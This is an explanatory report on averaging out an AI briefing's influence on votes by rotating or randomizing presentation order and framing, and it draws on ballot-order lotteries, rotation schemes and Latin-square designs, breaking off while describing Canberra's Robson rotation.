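# Randomizing framings and presentation order to average out AI influence

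## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

Randomized presentation is a proposed safeguard for votes in which people consult an artificial intelligence (AI) system before they decide. The system might brief a citizens' assembly on a housing plan, or answer residents' questions before a local referendum. It has to present its material in some order and wording, and both can affect how people vote. The safeguard gives different participants different orders or wordings, and the organizers count the votes as usual. If one wording moves some people toward yes and another moves about as many toward no, the effects roughly cancel out in the total, and no single presentation decides the outcome. Some jurisdictions already do something similar with paper ballots by rotating the order of candidates' names from one ballot to the next.

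AI briefings for such votes are plausible. DemocracyNext, an organization that promotes citizens' assemblies, describes tools that turn dense information packs into podcasts, videos and images. Researchers at Bocconi University point out that an assistant that selects and sorts sources on current events also influences how its users form opinions. AI can also influence what people do. In experiments that Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, conversations with AI models raised petition signing by 19.7 percentage points.

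As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a trial of the whole safeguard with AI advisers, though parts of it exist separately. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) and *The AI's Poker Face* (2026) report experiments that gave different people AI material with different stances, but these were designed to measure the AI's influence, and neither pooled votes to protect a decision from it. *The Wisdom of Artificial Deliberative Crowds* (2026) randomized the speaking order in every round of discussion, but the speakers were three AI agents. Columbia Business School describes applying the same remedy to the model instead of its audience. It says that ChatGPT's answers depend on the order and wording of the prompt, and that combining the answers to several differently worded prompts cancels the bias of any one of them. The case for the safeguard therefore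 has to rely on older work about choice, experiments and surveys.

### Frames, order and framing

The organizers hope to average out what choice theory calls frames. Salant and Rubinstein (2008), in *(A, f)*, define a frame as observable information that is irrelevant to a rational assessment of the options but still affects choice. Their examples include the order of candidates on a ballot and an online retailer's default option.

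Economists usually describe a choice problem as a set A of options. Salant and Rubinstein replace it with a pair (A, f), where f is one frame from a set F of possible frames. The function c(A, f) gives the option a person picks from A under f. In a yes-or-no vote, A is {yes, no}. A voter is consistent if c(A, f) is the same for every f in F, and presentation-dependent otherwise. Both labels depend on F. A voter who gives the same answer under two mild wordings may give a different one under a third, in which case adding the third wording to F would change the voter's label from consistent to presentation-dependent.

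A frame in this sense can be a sequence or a wording, and the two work differently enough that this report names them separately. Order is the sequence in which people see the same options, arguments or speakers. Framing is the wording or emphasis used to describe a question or an option. A participant's presentation is the order and framing they receive.

Presentation order is simpler to handle than framing because anyone can list every possible order. Two options have two possible orders, and five options have 120. Reversing a list usually leaves its content unchanged, but it can reverse the result. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, 2026) gives an example with five voters who may approve as many projects as they like. Two prefer project a, three prefer project b, and all five find both acceptable. Each voter goes through the projects in turn and approves one only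 if they prefer it to everything they have seen so far, a habit known as anchoring. If everyone sees a first, the two who prefer a approve only a, while the other three approve both. Project a wins by five approvals to three, although most of the voters prefer b. If everyone sees b first, b wins by five to two.

The direction of such effects is hard to guess in advance. According to Pew Research Center's *Writing Survey Questions*, people surveyed by telephone more often pick items they hear late in a list, while people who fill in a form themselves tend to pick items near the top. A spoken AI briefing and a written one could therefore favor opposite ends of the same list. Some lists also have a meaningful order. Pew keeps scales such as "excellent, good, only fair, poor" in sequence because the sequence helps people answer, and at most reverses them for part of the sample.

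No list of framings can be complete, because there is always another way to put something, and some of the alternatives change what the listener has to think about. Brugman (2025), in *Equivalence and emphasis frames*, distinguishes equivalent rewordings, which are logically interchangeable, from changes of emphasis, which bring in different considerations. For example, "two-thirds of voters favor the policy" and "one-third of voters oppose it" are equivalent because they describe the same split. A Pew poll from January 2003 shows a change of emphasis. When Pew asked Americans whether they favored military action in Iraq to end Saddam Hussein's rule, 68% did. When the question added that US forces might suffer thousands of casualties, 43% did.

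Casualties are a reason to oppose a war, so the added clause in Pew's question is not a frame by Salant and Rubinstein's definition, which excludes information with a real bearing on the choice. Organizers who average over equivalent rewordings remove the effect of arbitrary wording. If they average over emphases instead, they give participants different reasons and then count together the votes of people who have weighed different things. That may be defensible, but it needs a different justification. Averaging over emphases is also the more likely case in practice, because an AI system can hardly brief anyone on a contested policy without stressing some considerations over others. In political framing experiments, too, about nine in ten frames were emphasis frames, according to a review that Brugman cites.

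Even logically equivalent wordings can convey different information. A speaker who says that two-thirds are in favor is probably in favor too, and a listener can reasonably infer this. Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, therefore set a stricter standard, information equivalence, which holds only when a listener can infer nothing relevant to the decision from the speaker's choice of frame. Choosing the wording at random ought to help, since the choice then reflects no one's opinion, but participants have to know it was random, or they will still read a recommendation into the wording.

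### Three ways to assign presentations

For example, an assembly of 100 people might vote yes or no on a proposal after an AI briefing that comes in two framings, one favorable to yes and one favorable to no. Seventy-five members are consistent voters, with 40 for yes and 35 for no, and the other 25 follow whichever framing they receive. If everyone gets the pro-yes framing, the proposal passes 65 to 35. If everyone gets the pro-no framing, it fails 40 to 60. Whoever picks one framing for the whole assembly picks the result, as long as neither side has 50 or more consistent voters.

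The organizers can keep any one person from choosing the framing by picking one presentation by lot and showing it to everyone. A fair coin gives yes and no an equal chance of being favored. But after the toss, the assembly is in the same position as if someone had picked that framing on purpose, and 25 votes have all gone the same way.

Under rotation, the organizers assign the presentations by a fixed scheme so that an equal share of the assembly sees each one. For example, the 50 members in odd-numbered seats might get the pro-yes framing and the 50 in even-numbered seats the pro-no framing. Under independent randomization, the organizers make a separate random draw for each member, such as a coin toss. About 50 members then get each framing, but the split is exactly even only about 8% of the time.

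If members take their seats at random, each has a one-in-two chance of the pro-yes framing under all three schemes. The expected tally is also the same, at 52.5 (the 40 consistent yes votes plus half of the 25). The schemes differ in how one member's presentation relates to another's. In a single draw, every member gets the same presentation, so the effects of opposite framings can't offset each other, and the tally is either 65 or 40. With separate coin tosses, each member's framing is independent of the others'. Rotation goes a little further by guaranteeing that equal numbers of members see each framing.

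### Counterbalancing and split ballots

Researchers developed these schemes long before AI briefings existed. When participants go through several conditions in an experiment, the order may affect the results, so experimenters assign different participants to different orders, a practice called counterbalancing. According to a textbook page by Crump Lab, this stops order from becoming a confounding variable, one whose effect researchers could mistake for the effect they are studying.

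The standard tool is the Latin square, a grid in which each symbol occurs once in every row and once in every column. For three options, the rows can be ABC, CAB and BCA. If each row goes to a third of the participants, every option comes first, second and third equally often. The University of Waterloo's *Balanced Latin Square Generator* page identifies a weakness in this small square: the same sequences recur. B comes directly after A in two of the three rows, and A never comes directly after B. If the letters stand for arguments, and a strong argument makes the next one look weak, B is not treated equally even though it appears in each position equally often. Balanced Latin squares fix this by also making each item directly precede every other item equally often.

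Richardson (2018), in *The use of Latin-square designs in educational and psychological research*, traces the practical use of the Latin square to a French agronomist who fattened sixteen sheep on four diets in the 1780s. The statistician Ronald Fisher brought it into modern experiments in 1925, to keep differences in soil from distorting comparisons between crop treatments. Fisher insisted that the experimenter choose the square itself at random, a condition that later users often ignored. In 1939 a Scottish teacher, Nisbet, rotated four word lists among four groups of pupils to compare spelling tests. Two years later Thomson objected that every group had gone through the lists in the same cycle but started at different points.

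The objection also applies to the assembly. If the organizers happen to seat men and women alternately, an odd-even rotation gives all the men one framing and all the women the other. Drawing the seats by lot fixes this and still gives each framing to the same number of people. Tossing a coin for each member also avoids the seating problem, but the split may be uneven. *Pairs of Latin Squares to Counterbalance Sequential Effects and Pairing of Conditions* notes that randomization in experiments ensures balance in the long run, but the particular sequence that comes up may be unacceptable. An assembly usually votes once, so it can't rely on long-run balance.

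Survey researchers arrived at the same methods by studying question wording. In 1941 Donald Rugg published a split-ballot experiment, in which random halves of a sample answer different versions of a question. Interviewers asked one half whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other half whether it should forbid them. Seventy-five percent would not allow the speeches, but only 54% would forbid them. Frankovic, in *Forbid Or Allow?*, notes that Rugg's interviewers could have alternated the two questions (rotation) or flipped a coin (independent randomization). Frankovic adds that gaps this large are the exception, and that a 1989 experiment about a speech by an admitted communist found almost no gap (35% against 34%).

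Rugg used the split to detect an effect of wording. Others have since used it as a remedy. Pew randomizes many of its lists of answers, and acknowledges that this spreads order effects randomly rather than eliminating them. Bloem and Rahman (2024), in *What I say depends on how you ask*, go further and recommend randomizing the framing of attitude questions across respondents. They put positive or negative versions of six statements about mobile banking to 3,931 people in Bangladesh, and the reported attitudes differed by 7 to 21 percentage points. They argue that giving everyone the same version makes the distortion a systematic feature of the data that researchers cannot correct afterwards.

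Bloem and Rahman also propose reporting the result under each framing and treating the two figures as bounds on the true one. A researcher can publish that range, but an assembly cannot use it, because it has to pass or reject the proposal and so must act on the pooled count. Pooling the two halves of Rugg's sample puts opposition to the speeches at 64.5% of Americans, a figure that neither question produced and that a third wording would probably have shifted.

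### What cancels, what becomes noise, and who controls the set

Moving the method from surveys to votes therefore raises three questions: how much of the AI's influence cancels out in the total, how much remains in the count as noise, and who controls the set of framings.

Opposed framings cancel out only if they shift opinion by similar amounts in opposite directions. The example assumes this, since each of the 25 members follows either framing equally readily. Real framings may have unequal effects. In *The AI's Poker Face*, conversations with an AI that took one of two opposed stances shifted opinion by 0.96 in one direction and 0.38 in the other, relative to a control group. An even mix of those conversations would have left a net shift.

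Noise can matter even when the pulls are perfectly matched. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou observe that a collective decision may have to be robust in every instance, not just on average across randomizations. In their example with five voters, if a coin toss decides each voter's order, project b, which most of them prefer, can expect 4 approvals against 3.5 for project a. Yet a still wins in 3 cases out of 16 and ties in another 5. Such results would be less likely with a larger electorate, but an assembly of 100 is not very large.

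Someone then has to choose the set of framings, which means writing them and deciding how often each one appears. Drawing from the set at random does not make the set itself fair. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a US think tank, counts the concentration of deliberative infrastructure in private hands among the risks of using AI in deliberation, and a company that supplies the briefings might well supply the set too. Suppose it offers the assembly three equally weighted framings, one favorable to yes and two favorable to no. Any auditor could confirm that every draw is honest, yet the expected yes vote falls from 52.5 to about 48.3, and on average the proposal now fails.

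## Rotated and randomized ballots in practice

Elections provide the longest record of varying a presentation to protect a vote. They are simpler than an AI briefing because only the order of the names changes. California is especially useful to study because it combines a lottery with rotation for some offices and uses only the lottery for others.

### The Santa Monica case

In April 1973, Santa Monica, California, held an election for four city council seats. The city's rules put incumbents at the top of the ballot and everyone else below them in alphabetical order. Two challengers sued. After a four-day trial, the judge found that candidates in the top four positions received votes they would not have received lower down. There was no time to print rotated ballots, so the judge told the city to set the order by lot.

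The city appealed, and in 1975 the California Supreme Court unanimously ruled against it. In *Gould v. Grubb*, Tobriner (1975) wrote for the court that reserving the top places for incumbents dilutes the votes of everyone who supports another candidate. In a close race, a candidate with fewer deliberate supporters could win on the votes of people who had no real preference. The city argued that its rule helped voters find the incumbent quickly, but Tobriner replied that a label next to the name would work just as well. The court also rejected alphabetical order, because it favors the same surnames at every election.

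Tobriner called rotation the most equitable system but declined to impose it as the replacement for these rules. He also considered a lottery acceptable, because it gives each candidate an equal chance of being listed first and does not keep disadvantaging the same class of candidates. The same year, the state legislature passed a new procedure that uses both methods.

### How the lottery and the rotation work

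The California Secretary of State's office runs the lottery and says it takes place on the 82nd day before an election. Under *Section 13112* of the California Elections Code (2015), officials write each letter of the alphabet on a slip of paper and fold it into an opaque capsule. The capsules must match in weight, color, size, shape and texture. Officials shake them vigorously in a container and take them out one at a time, and the sequence of letters becomes the "randomized alphabet" for that election.

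Keller (2026), in *Primary Election*, informed county officials that the randomized alphabet for the 2026 primary began Q, T, P, W, Z, M. The officials apply it to each letter of a surname in turn. Campbell and Carlson share their first two letters, so the third decides their order. M was sixth in the draw and R was tenth, so any Campbell appeared above any Carlson.

The public can watch the draws. Before the November 2026 election, YubaNet's *Why is Z Before A?* (2026) included a county's invitation to attend its draw and details of the online broadcasts of the county and state draws. Outsiders can also check the results afterwards. *Estimating Causal Effects of Ballot Order from a Randomized Natural Experiment* (Ho and Imai, 2008) examined 23 of the drawn alphabets and found no sign that some letters tended to come before others.

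For statewide offices, California sets the order of candidates by lottery, then rotates it through the state's 80 Assembly (lower house) districts so that no candidate is first on every ballot. District 1 uses the lottery order. In District 2 the top name moves to the bottom and the others move up one place, and so on through District 80. If there are five candidates, each is first in 16 districts. If there are seven, three of them are first in 12 districts and the other four in 11.

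Other offices get less rotation or none. Candidates for the US Congress rotate only among the Assembly districts inside their own congressional district. Candidates for the state legislature do not rotate, although each county draws its own order if a legislative district crosses county lines. In city council races and most school board races, every voter sees the same order, drawn once in the lottery.

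### Rules in other places

Alaska now rotates the names of statewide candidates from one state house district to the next. In 1998 the state's Supreme Court upheld the legislature's decision to end an earlier rotation system. Alvarez, Sinclair and Hasen (2005), in *How Much is Enough?*, report that the court considered the burden on candidates minor and accepted the state's interest in avoiding confusion and saving about $64,000 in printing per election cycle.

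The Australian state of Tasmania goes further than California or Alaska. Its system, known as Robson rotation, uses many versions of the ballot paper, which differ in the order of names within each party's column. Voters at the same polling place can therefore receive different orders, whereas everyone in a California Assembly district sees the same one.

Some states base ballot order on past election results. Florida gives the top position to candidates from the party that won the last governor's race (Soule, 2026, *Why are Republicans listed first on Florida's ballots?*). The law dates to 1951, when Democrats dominated the state (WUFT, 2020). Republicans have won every election for governor since 1998, so the rule now favors them. A federal trial judge held it unconstitutional in 2019, but an appeals court restored it the next year without endorsing it. The appeals court found that the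 Democratic plaintiffs had not proved an injury and had sued the wrong official, since county election supervisors put the names in order (WUSF, 2020).

Arizona also orders its ballots by party performance (Fischer, 2026, *Party performance decides ballot order in Arizona elections*). In 1958, the state's Supreme Court struck down alphabetical order on voting machines on the ground that it penalized candidates for their surnames. A rule based on past results has the same defect that the California court found in putting incumbents first, because the beneficiaries are known in advance and are already winning.

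### How much first place is worth

Rotation also lets researchers measure the effect of position, because each candidate is listed first in some districts and lower down in others. Ho and Imai used this to study 473 candidates in 80 statewide California races between 1978 and 2002. For each candidate, they compared the average vote share in districts where the name came first with the average in all other districts.

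In general elections, Ho and Imai found that being listed first had no detectable effect for the major parties. The estimated effect was a gain of 0.05 percentage points for Democrats and a loss of 0.06 for Republicans, both far smaller than their margins of error. Minor-party candidates typically gained 0.2 to 0.6 points, which is a lot for a candidate with 1% of the vote. In primaries, candidates of all parties benefited, with Democrats gaining 1.9 points and Republicans 2.2. Ho and Imai attribute the difference to party labels, which save voters the effort of weighing up each candidate in a general election but can't help them choose in a primary, where all the candidates have the same label.

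If that is right, nonpartisan races should also show a clear effect, and they do. The article's abstract puts the gain at three points and the main text at two. The detailed estimates are 1.95 points in general elections and 3.44 in primaries, so each rounded figure fits one type of election. The only nonpartisan office in the data was the state's superintendent of education. Voters may have relied on the order because there were no party labels or because few of them had heard of the candidates, and the data can't distinguish between these explanations.

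Ho and Imai also estimate that ballot order might have changed the winner in as many as 12% of primaries. In 7 of the 59 contests, the runner-up's gain from being listed first could plausibly have matched or exceeded the winner's margin. (A caption in the same article gives 4 contests instead of 7.) California rotated the names in these primaries, so each runner-up was already listed first on some ballots. The 12% is therefore an upper estimate of the share of results that could have been different if the runner-up had come first on every ballot.

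Meredith and Salant (2012), in *On the Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order Effects*, studied 7,846 California races for city council, school board and community college board between 1995 and 2008, none of which rotated the order of candidates. They could not compare a candidate's results in different positions, so they counted how often first-listed candidates won. If order made no difference, these candidates should have won 50.3% of the time, given the number of seats and candidates in each race. They won 55.1% of the time. The 4.8-point difference means that being listed first won candidates about one in ten of the races they would otherwise have lost.

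The advantage of being listed first mostly hurt candidates in the middle of the ballot. In the 523 races with five candidates for two seats, about 209 winners would have come from each position if order had no effect. Instead, 247 came from the first position, 174 from the fourth and 212 from the last. Winners from the top of the ballot were also more likely to lose the next election, which would make sense if some of them were weaker candidates whose ballot position had helped them win.

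It is less clear why being listed first helps. A common theory is that voters go down the list and stop at the first acceptable name. Meredith and Salant point out that when voters can choose two or three people, this habit should help the second name as much as the first, because every voter still has a vote left when they reach it. But second-listed candidates won less often than first-listed ones.

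The largest estimates come from Texas, where each county draws its own ballot order for primaries. In a study of the state's 2014 primaries and runoffs, the economist Darren Grant found that moving from last to first on the ballot raised a candidate's share of the vote by nearly ten percentage points in low-profile contests, such as those for judgeships. The effect was much smaller in the few prominent races.

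### Why the estimates differ

Some of these numbers measure different things. Ho and Imai compare first place with the average of all other places, while Grant compares it with last place. Meredith and Salant's 4.8 points are a change in the chance of winning, which can be much larger than the shift in votes when races are close. Effects are also small in elections where voters have party labels or know the candidates well, and large where they have neither. A local referendum often lacks party labels too, so the low-profile contests are probably a better guide to it than a presidential race. The effect on members of a citizens' assembly is harder to predict from these elections, because members may have studied the question for weeks.

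The method of analysis can matter even more than the type of election. Krosnick, Miller and Tichy estimated that George W. Bush gained more than nine points in California in 2000 from being listed first on the ballot instead of last. Ho and Imai found that the share of registered Republicans, which ballot order could not have affected, varied across the same groups of districts in almost the same way. By chance, the rotation had put Bush first in more Republican areas. When they compared the districts that listed Bush first with all the others, his gain fell to about one point and was no longer statistically significant. Comparing first place with last also implied that Al Gore lost 4.5 points by being listed first, which is hard to explain as an effect of order.

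This can happen because California makes only one random draw per election. The draw fixes the order in District 1, and the order in the other 79 districts follows automatically. The districts are also arranged from north to south rather than randomly. Texas counties draw separately, so a candidate is less likely to come first mainly in places that already favor them.

Alvarez and colleagues are the most skeptical of ballot-order effects. They analyzed eight statewide races in California's 1998 general election by census tract, adjusting for party registration, ideology and other voter characteristics. Of their 44 estimates for being listed first, 12 showed a significant gain and 18 a significant loss. The estimates for being listed last showed 13 significant gains and 20 significant losses. They concluded that first place brings no systematic advantage and that any effects are usually small.

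For major parties in general elections, this agrees with Ho and Imai. The many significant gains and losses are more doubtful. The data cover thousands of census tracts, but all the tracts in an Assembly district share one order, and every order in the state comes from the same draw. Ho and Imai showed that ignoring this makes results look more certain than they are. Alvarez and colleagues also did not study primaries or local races, where the evidence for an effect is strongest. Two of the three disclose that they had worked as experts for the city of Compton in a lawsuit over ballot order.

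That lawsuit shows how hard it is to correct an election afterwards. The mayor of Compton, California, lost a runoff in 2001 by 281 votes and argued that the city clerk had used the wrong randomized alphabet. The trial judge relied on a study of three Ohio counties to move votes from the winner to the mayor, and declared the mayor elected. A higher court reversed the decision. Alvarez and colleagues estimate that first place would have brought the mayor between 61 and 104 extra votes, too few to change the result. They accept that a legislature may choose rotation as a precaution, but they argue that no court should reassign votes based on an average from other elections. Anyone who suspects that an AI briefing has tilted a vote would have the same problem, since a typical effect from other votes is weak evidence of how many votes the briefing moved in this one.

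### Equal chances and equal exposure

A single lottery is fair because each candidate has an equal chance of being listed first, while rotation is fair because each candidate is listed first in an equal, or nearly equal, number of districts.

Equal chances may be enough for candidates as a group, since over many elections a lottery favors no surname or party. This is why Tobriner could accept a lottery while rejecting alphabetical order. But his main argument was that ballot order could dilute people's votes and let a candidate with less real support win. In any single election, a lottery leaves both problems in place and only makes it unpredictable who will suffer from them. The local races that Meredith and Salant studied all had a fair lottery, and the order still decided some of them.

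A one-off referendum has no later draw to offset the advantage one option gets from the first, so equal exposure protects its voters better, provided the favored position helps each option about equally. On ballots it often doesn't; for example, its effect differs between major and minor parties. The next section covers the consequences.

Giving candidates equal exposure costs more because officials have to print extra versions of ballots and sample ballots, sometimes in several languages. Alvarez and colleagues describe this burden and also mention voter confusion. In California's 2003 recall election, 135 people ran to replace the governor, and rotation meant that none of them could tell supporters to look for the same number on every ballot. These objections matter less for an AI briefing, which needs no printing and can be ordered differently for each reader while the ballot stays the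 same.

### What campaigns do with a known draw

A lottery can also change campaigns before anyone votes. In Colombia, each municipality draws lots to decide where the parties' lists of candidates appear on the ballot for its council. Gulzar, Robinson and Ruiz (2020), in *How Campaigns Respond to Ballot Position*, studied all 1,099 of these ballots from 2015. Lists in the top row won 0.9 percentage points more of the vote than lists lower down, which averaged 12.6%. Top-row lists also raised about 12.5% more money and spent about 12.3% more.

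The campaigns had about three months between the lottery and the election. Spending was similar before the lottery, and the gap opened only afterwards, mostly in the last weeks. The extra money came mainly from the candidates themselves. Colombian parties can run open lists, on which voters choose individual candidates, or closed lists, on which the party ranks them. Only candidates in the middle and lower places on open lists spent more. Those at the top had less to gain because they were usually well known and likely to win anyway.

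Part of the benefit of the top row may therefore have come from extra campaigning. Gulzar and colleagues speculate that the spending could account for about 0.25 of the 0.9 points. This part of the analysis is weaker because the lottery randomized the rows but not the spending, and lists that spend more may be more popular for other reasons.

California's 82 days are almost as long. Ho and Imai thought it unlikely that campaigns there would react, partly because the draw comes after candidates have entered the race. That timing stops parties from picking candidates to suit the order, but Colombian parties had also registered their lists before the lottery, and their candidates still responded to it. Statewide candidates in California have less to respond to, because rotation lists them first in only some districts. A city council candidate who draws the top position knows they will be first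 on every ballot, so some of the advantage that Meredith and Salant measured may come from harder campaigning.

The organizers of a referendum would face the same problem if they drew one briefing order for all residents and announced it months ahead. The favored side would know it had an advantage and could use this to raise money. The organizers could prevent this by holding the draw in public just before the briefings begin. If they instead drew a separate order for each resident, neither side would have an advantage to exploit.

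## What balanced assignment cancels, and when

Rotation puts every option in every position equally often. Whether this makes the comparison fair depends on how each position affects each option. A simple model shows when these effects cancel, and elections show where the model fails.

### The additive model

Suppose an option's support is the sum of two parts. The first is its underlying support, s(A) for option A, which it would get if position made no difference. The second is a position effect, b(1) for first place, b(2) for second and so on, which is the same whichever option is in that place. If A comes third, for example, its support is s(A) + b(3).

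With J options, a balanced scheme shows each option in each position to a fraction 1/J of the participants. A's support in the whole group is then

s(A) + [b(1) + b(2) + … + b(J)] / J

The second term is the average of the position effects. It doesn't depend on A, so B's total includes the same term, and subtracting B's total from A's leaves s(A) − s(B). This works however large the position effects are, and the organizers don't need to measure them.

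For example, suppose the underlying support for three options is 36% for A, 34% for B and 30% for C. First place adds 4 points, second place costs 3 and third place costs 1. A third of the participants see each order:

| Order shown | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 40 | 31 | 29 |
| BCA | 35 | 38 | 27 |
| CAB | 33 | 33 | 34 |
| Average | 36 | 34 | 30 |

Each order produces a different winner, but averaging across the orders recovers the underlying figures. The match is exact because everyone here has one vote, so whatever one position gains, the others lose. If people can approve several projects, the average position bonus may be above zero. All the totals then rise by the same amount, which doesn't affect comparisons between projects but could push one over a fixed threshold such as 50% approval.

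The groups that see different orders don't need to have the same opinions. If B's supporters are concentrated in the group that sees ABC, their votes still count once each, and the position effects still average out. Differences of this kind misled researchers about George W. Bush's gain from first place in California, but they would not have biased the election under this model. The position effects do need to be the same size in each group. If first place is worth 6 points in one group and 2 in another, the option listed first in the more responsive group ends up with an advantage.

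The model also assumes that each person's vote depends only on the order that person saw. This may not hold in an assembly, where members talk to one another, and a later section covers that case.

### Why orders suit averaging

There are J! = J × (J − 1) × … × 1 ways to order J options. Each option occupies each position in (J − 1)! of them, so with five options, each comes first in 24 of the 120 orders. Swapping any two options throughout the full list gives the same 120 orders, so neither has an advantage and there is no need to decide which orders are fair. Framings have no such complete list, so someone has to choose which ones to use.

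The symmetry helps even when position effects don't add the same amount to every option's vote share. To compare types of candidate, Meredith and Salant modeled each candidate's attractiveness as the sum of a position effect, an incumbency effect and an unobserved quality, and used a formula to convert attractiveness into a chance of finishing first. If vote shares followed the same formula, a position effect that raised one option from 50% to 55% would raise another from 10% to only about 12%, so balanced assignment would no longer recover the exact underlying margins.

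Averaging over all presentation orders would still rank the options correctly, as long as the nudge was the same for every option and people differed only by chance in how attractive they found each one. Every order can be paired with the one in which A and B trade places. If A is more attractive than B, A's combined share of choices across the two orders is larger than B's. The complete set of orders consists entirely of such pairs, so A also finishes ahead overall. Simple rotation balances the positions of J options with only J orders, but with three or more options it doesn't contain these pairs, so this argument doesn't guarantee that it ranks them correctly.

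### Covering every position

Even J orders can be too many. California's 2003 recall election had 135 candidates but only 80 districts to rotate them through, so 55 candidates were never listed first. *Who Misvotes?* (Shue and Luttmer 2006) reports that a candidate named Leonard was last in District 1. By District 80, Leonard had risen only to 56th place.

Balance also has to hold across people, which is harder when a ballot contains several lists. Hawkey (2008), in *A discussion paper on Robson rotation in Tasmania*, explains that a ballot with one column of three names and another of four needs 12 versions for both columns to rotate evenly. Hawkey also warns that each bundle of 100 ballot papers should contain an even mix of orders, or a candidate could have a larger advantage at one polling place than at another.

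An AI briefing avoids the limit that districts imposed in the recall, but the organizers would still need to check who had read it. If participants who see a long technical argument first are more likely to give up, those who vote may not be evenly split across the orders.

### When first place helps some options more

Balanced assignment cancels the position effect only if that effect is the same for every option. Doncaster and Davey state the equivalent assumption for the statistical analysis of Latin squares, that the factors do not interact.

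Without that assumption, balanced assignment doesn't fully cancel the order effect. Let f(A) be the support A gains from coming first instead of elsewhere, and suppose the other positions are equivalent. Under a balanced scheme, A's total is its support in the other positions plus f(A)/J. The comparison between A and B therefore includes an extra [f(A) − f(B)]/J.

Such differences exist in California's local elections. *Alphabet Soup* (Freeder, de Benedictis-Kessner and Bernhard, 2025) analyzed 29,076 of these elections from 1995 to 2021, using the state's alphabet lottery as a natural experiment. Being listed first raised a non-white woman's chance of winning by almost nine percentage points, but a white man's by just under 2.5. The researchers inferred gender and ethnicity from candidates' names, so some labels will be wrong.

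The differences in vote share are smaller. Among non-incumbents, first place raised non-white candidates' vote share by 1.9 points and white candidates' by 1.2. Non-white women gained slightly more than non-white men, and women slightly more than men overall, but neither difference was statistically significant. The much wider gap in the chance of winning may partly reflect how close these candidates' races were.

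These local elections set ballot order by lottery and don't rotate it, so the candidate listed first gets the whole advantage. With full rotation in a five-candidate race, a non-white candidate would get a fifth of 1.9 points and a white candidate a fifth of 1.2, a difference of 0.14 points. This remaining inequality would matter only in an extremely close race.

Strong candidates may also gain more than weak ones from being listed first. Meredith and Salant compared vote shares at the same percentile for candidates listed first and candidates listed elsewhere. In races with five to nine candidates, the gain from being listed first was about 2.5 percentage points at the 10th percentile and 4.4 at the 90th. In races with three or four candidates, it was about 1.5 points across the percentiles. Rotating the order in a large field could therefore leave the strongest candidates with a slightly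 bigger lead than they would have had without position effects.

Freeder and colleagues argue that first place draws attention to candidates whom voters would otherwise overlook. This fits their finding that the difference in how much first place helps white and non-white candidates depends on when the race is held. In local races held alongside presidential elections, first place added 3.4 points for non-white women and 0.6 for white women. In those held alongside midterm elections, it added 2 points for non-white men and 0.8 for white men. Local races held apart from both were the only ones where they found no meaningful differences by race or gender. The ballot is shorter in those races, and voters may know more. A well-informed citizens' assembly may resemble these last races, though nobody has tested this.

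The gain also varied by county for non-white candidates, from about 3 points in the least Democratic counties to about 1 point in the most Democratic. For white candidates it stayed near 1 point everywhere. This variation matters if organizers assign one order to each district, as California does for statewide offices, because a candidate might be listed first where that helps most. Mixing the orders within each district avoids the problem.

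Some leftover differences may not be distortions. In two-candidate races in less Democratic counties, non-white candidates listed second received about 3 points less than white candidates listed second, while the two groups did about equally well when listed first. If voters had simply been overlooking the non-white candidates, listing them first may have brought their results closer to what attentive voters would have decided. The additive model can't settle this because it takes underlying support as given, and there is no unordered ballot to compare against.

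The problem is harder to see in a yes-or-no vote. Suppose 56% vote yes when the case for yes comes first, and 46% when it comes second. The no vote is then 44% in the first group and 54% in the second, so each side gains 10 points by going first. These gains are always equal when there are two options and everyone votes, but going first may still distort the two sides' support unequally. If underlying support for yes were 49%, going first would have raised yes by 7 points and no by only 3. The average of the two groups would be 51%, and the proposal would pass. Comparing the two orders cannot reveal this error because it shows only the 10-point swing, not the underlying support.

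### When neighbors matter

An option's support can also depend on which option comes just before it. In *The Causes and Consequences of Ballot Order-Effects*, an early version of their study, Meredith and Salant (2007) reported that candidates did worse when listed directly after a higher-quality candidate, and they therefore recommended more sophisticated rotation. The published article does not include this finding, so the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for their result about being listed first.

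Simple rotation would do little about such an effect because, like the small Latin square described earlier, it keeps neighbors together. The alternative in the right-hand column is a Williams square, a type of balanced Latin square:

| Simple rotation | Williams square |
|---|---|
| ABCD | ABDC |
| BCDA | BCAD |
| CDAB | CDBA |
| DABC | DACB |

Both schemes put every option in every position once. In the simple rotation, B comes directly after A in three of the four orders, while C and D never come directly after A. In the Williams square, every option comes directly after every other option exactly once. Penn State's *Definitions with a Crossover Design* also compares two Latin squares with four treatments, only one of which is balanced in this way.

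The choice between simple rotation and a Williams square can decide a vote. Suppose people can approve as many projects as they like, and whichever project comes directly after A loses 4 points of approval. Under simple rotation, B follows A in three of the four orders, so it loses 3 points on average, while C and D lose nothing. If B and C are equally popular, B finishes 3 points behind C. With the Williams square, B, C and D each lose 1 point on average, so the comparison among them is fair.

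Balancing the neighbors spreads the loss evenly among A's rivals, but A still benefits because it can't come after itself. It loses nothing while its rivals lose a point each, so its lead over them grows by a point. Using all 24 orders would not help, since B would still come directly after A in a quarter of them (6 of 24).

The square is built by placing the letters in a circle, with A following D. The first row, ABDC, moves forward one step from A to B, two from B to D and three from D to C. Each later row replaces every letter with the next one in the circle. Because the three steps have different lengths, each letter directly follows every other letter exactly once. In a simple rotation, every step has length one, so the same few pairs recur.

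This method fails for an odd number of options. With five, the steps of one, two, three and four add up to ten, which is two full turns of the circle, so the row would end on the letter it began with. *Experimental Designs Balanced for the Estimation of Residual Effects of Treatments* (Williams, 1949) gives the general rule: J options need J orders if J is even and 2J if J is odd. Five options therefore need ten orders, and three need all six possible orders. Two options need only AB and BA, so an ordinary yes-or-no vote balances its neighbors automatically.

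An item can also affect more than the one right after it. Williams showed how to balance the influence of all preceding items with J(J − 1) orders when these effects simply add up and J, the number of items, is a prime or a power of a prime. That makes 20 orders for five items and 42 for seven.

### What happened in Canberra

The Australian Capital Territory (ACT), which contains Canberra, discovered the neighbor problem in its elections. Voters there rank the candidates, and when a candidate drops out of the count, that candidate's votes pass to each voter's next preference. The territory had adopted Robson rotation, the Tasmanian system, with as many versions of each party's column as the party had candidates.

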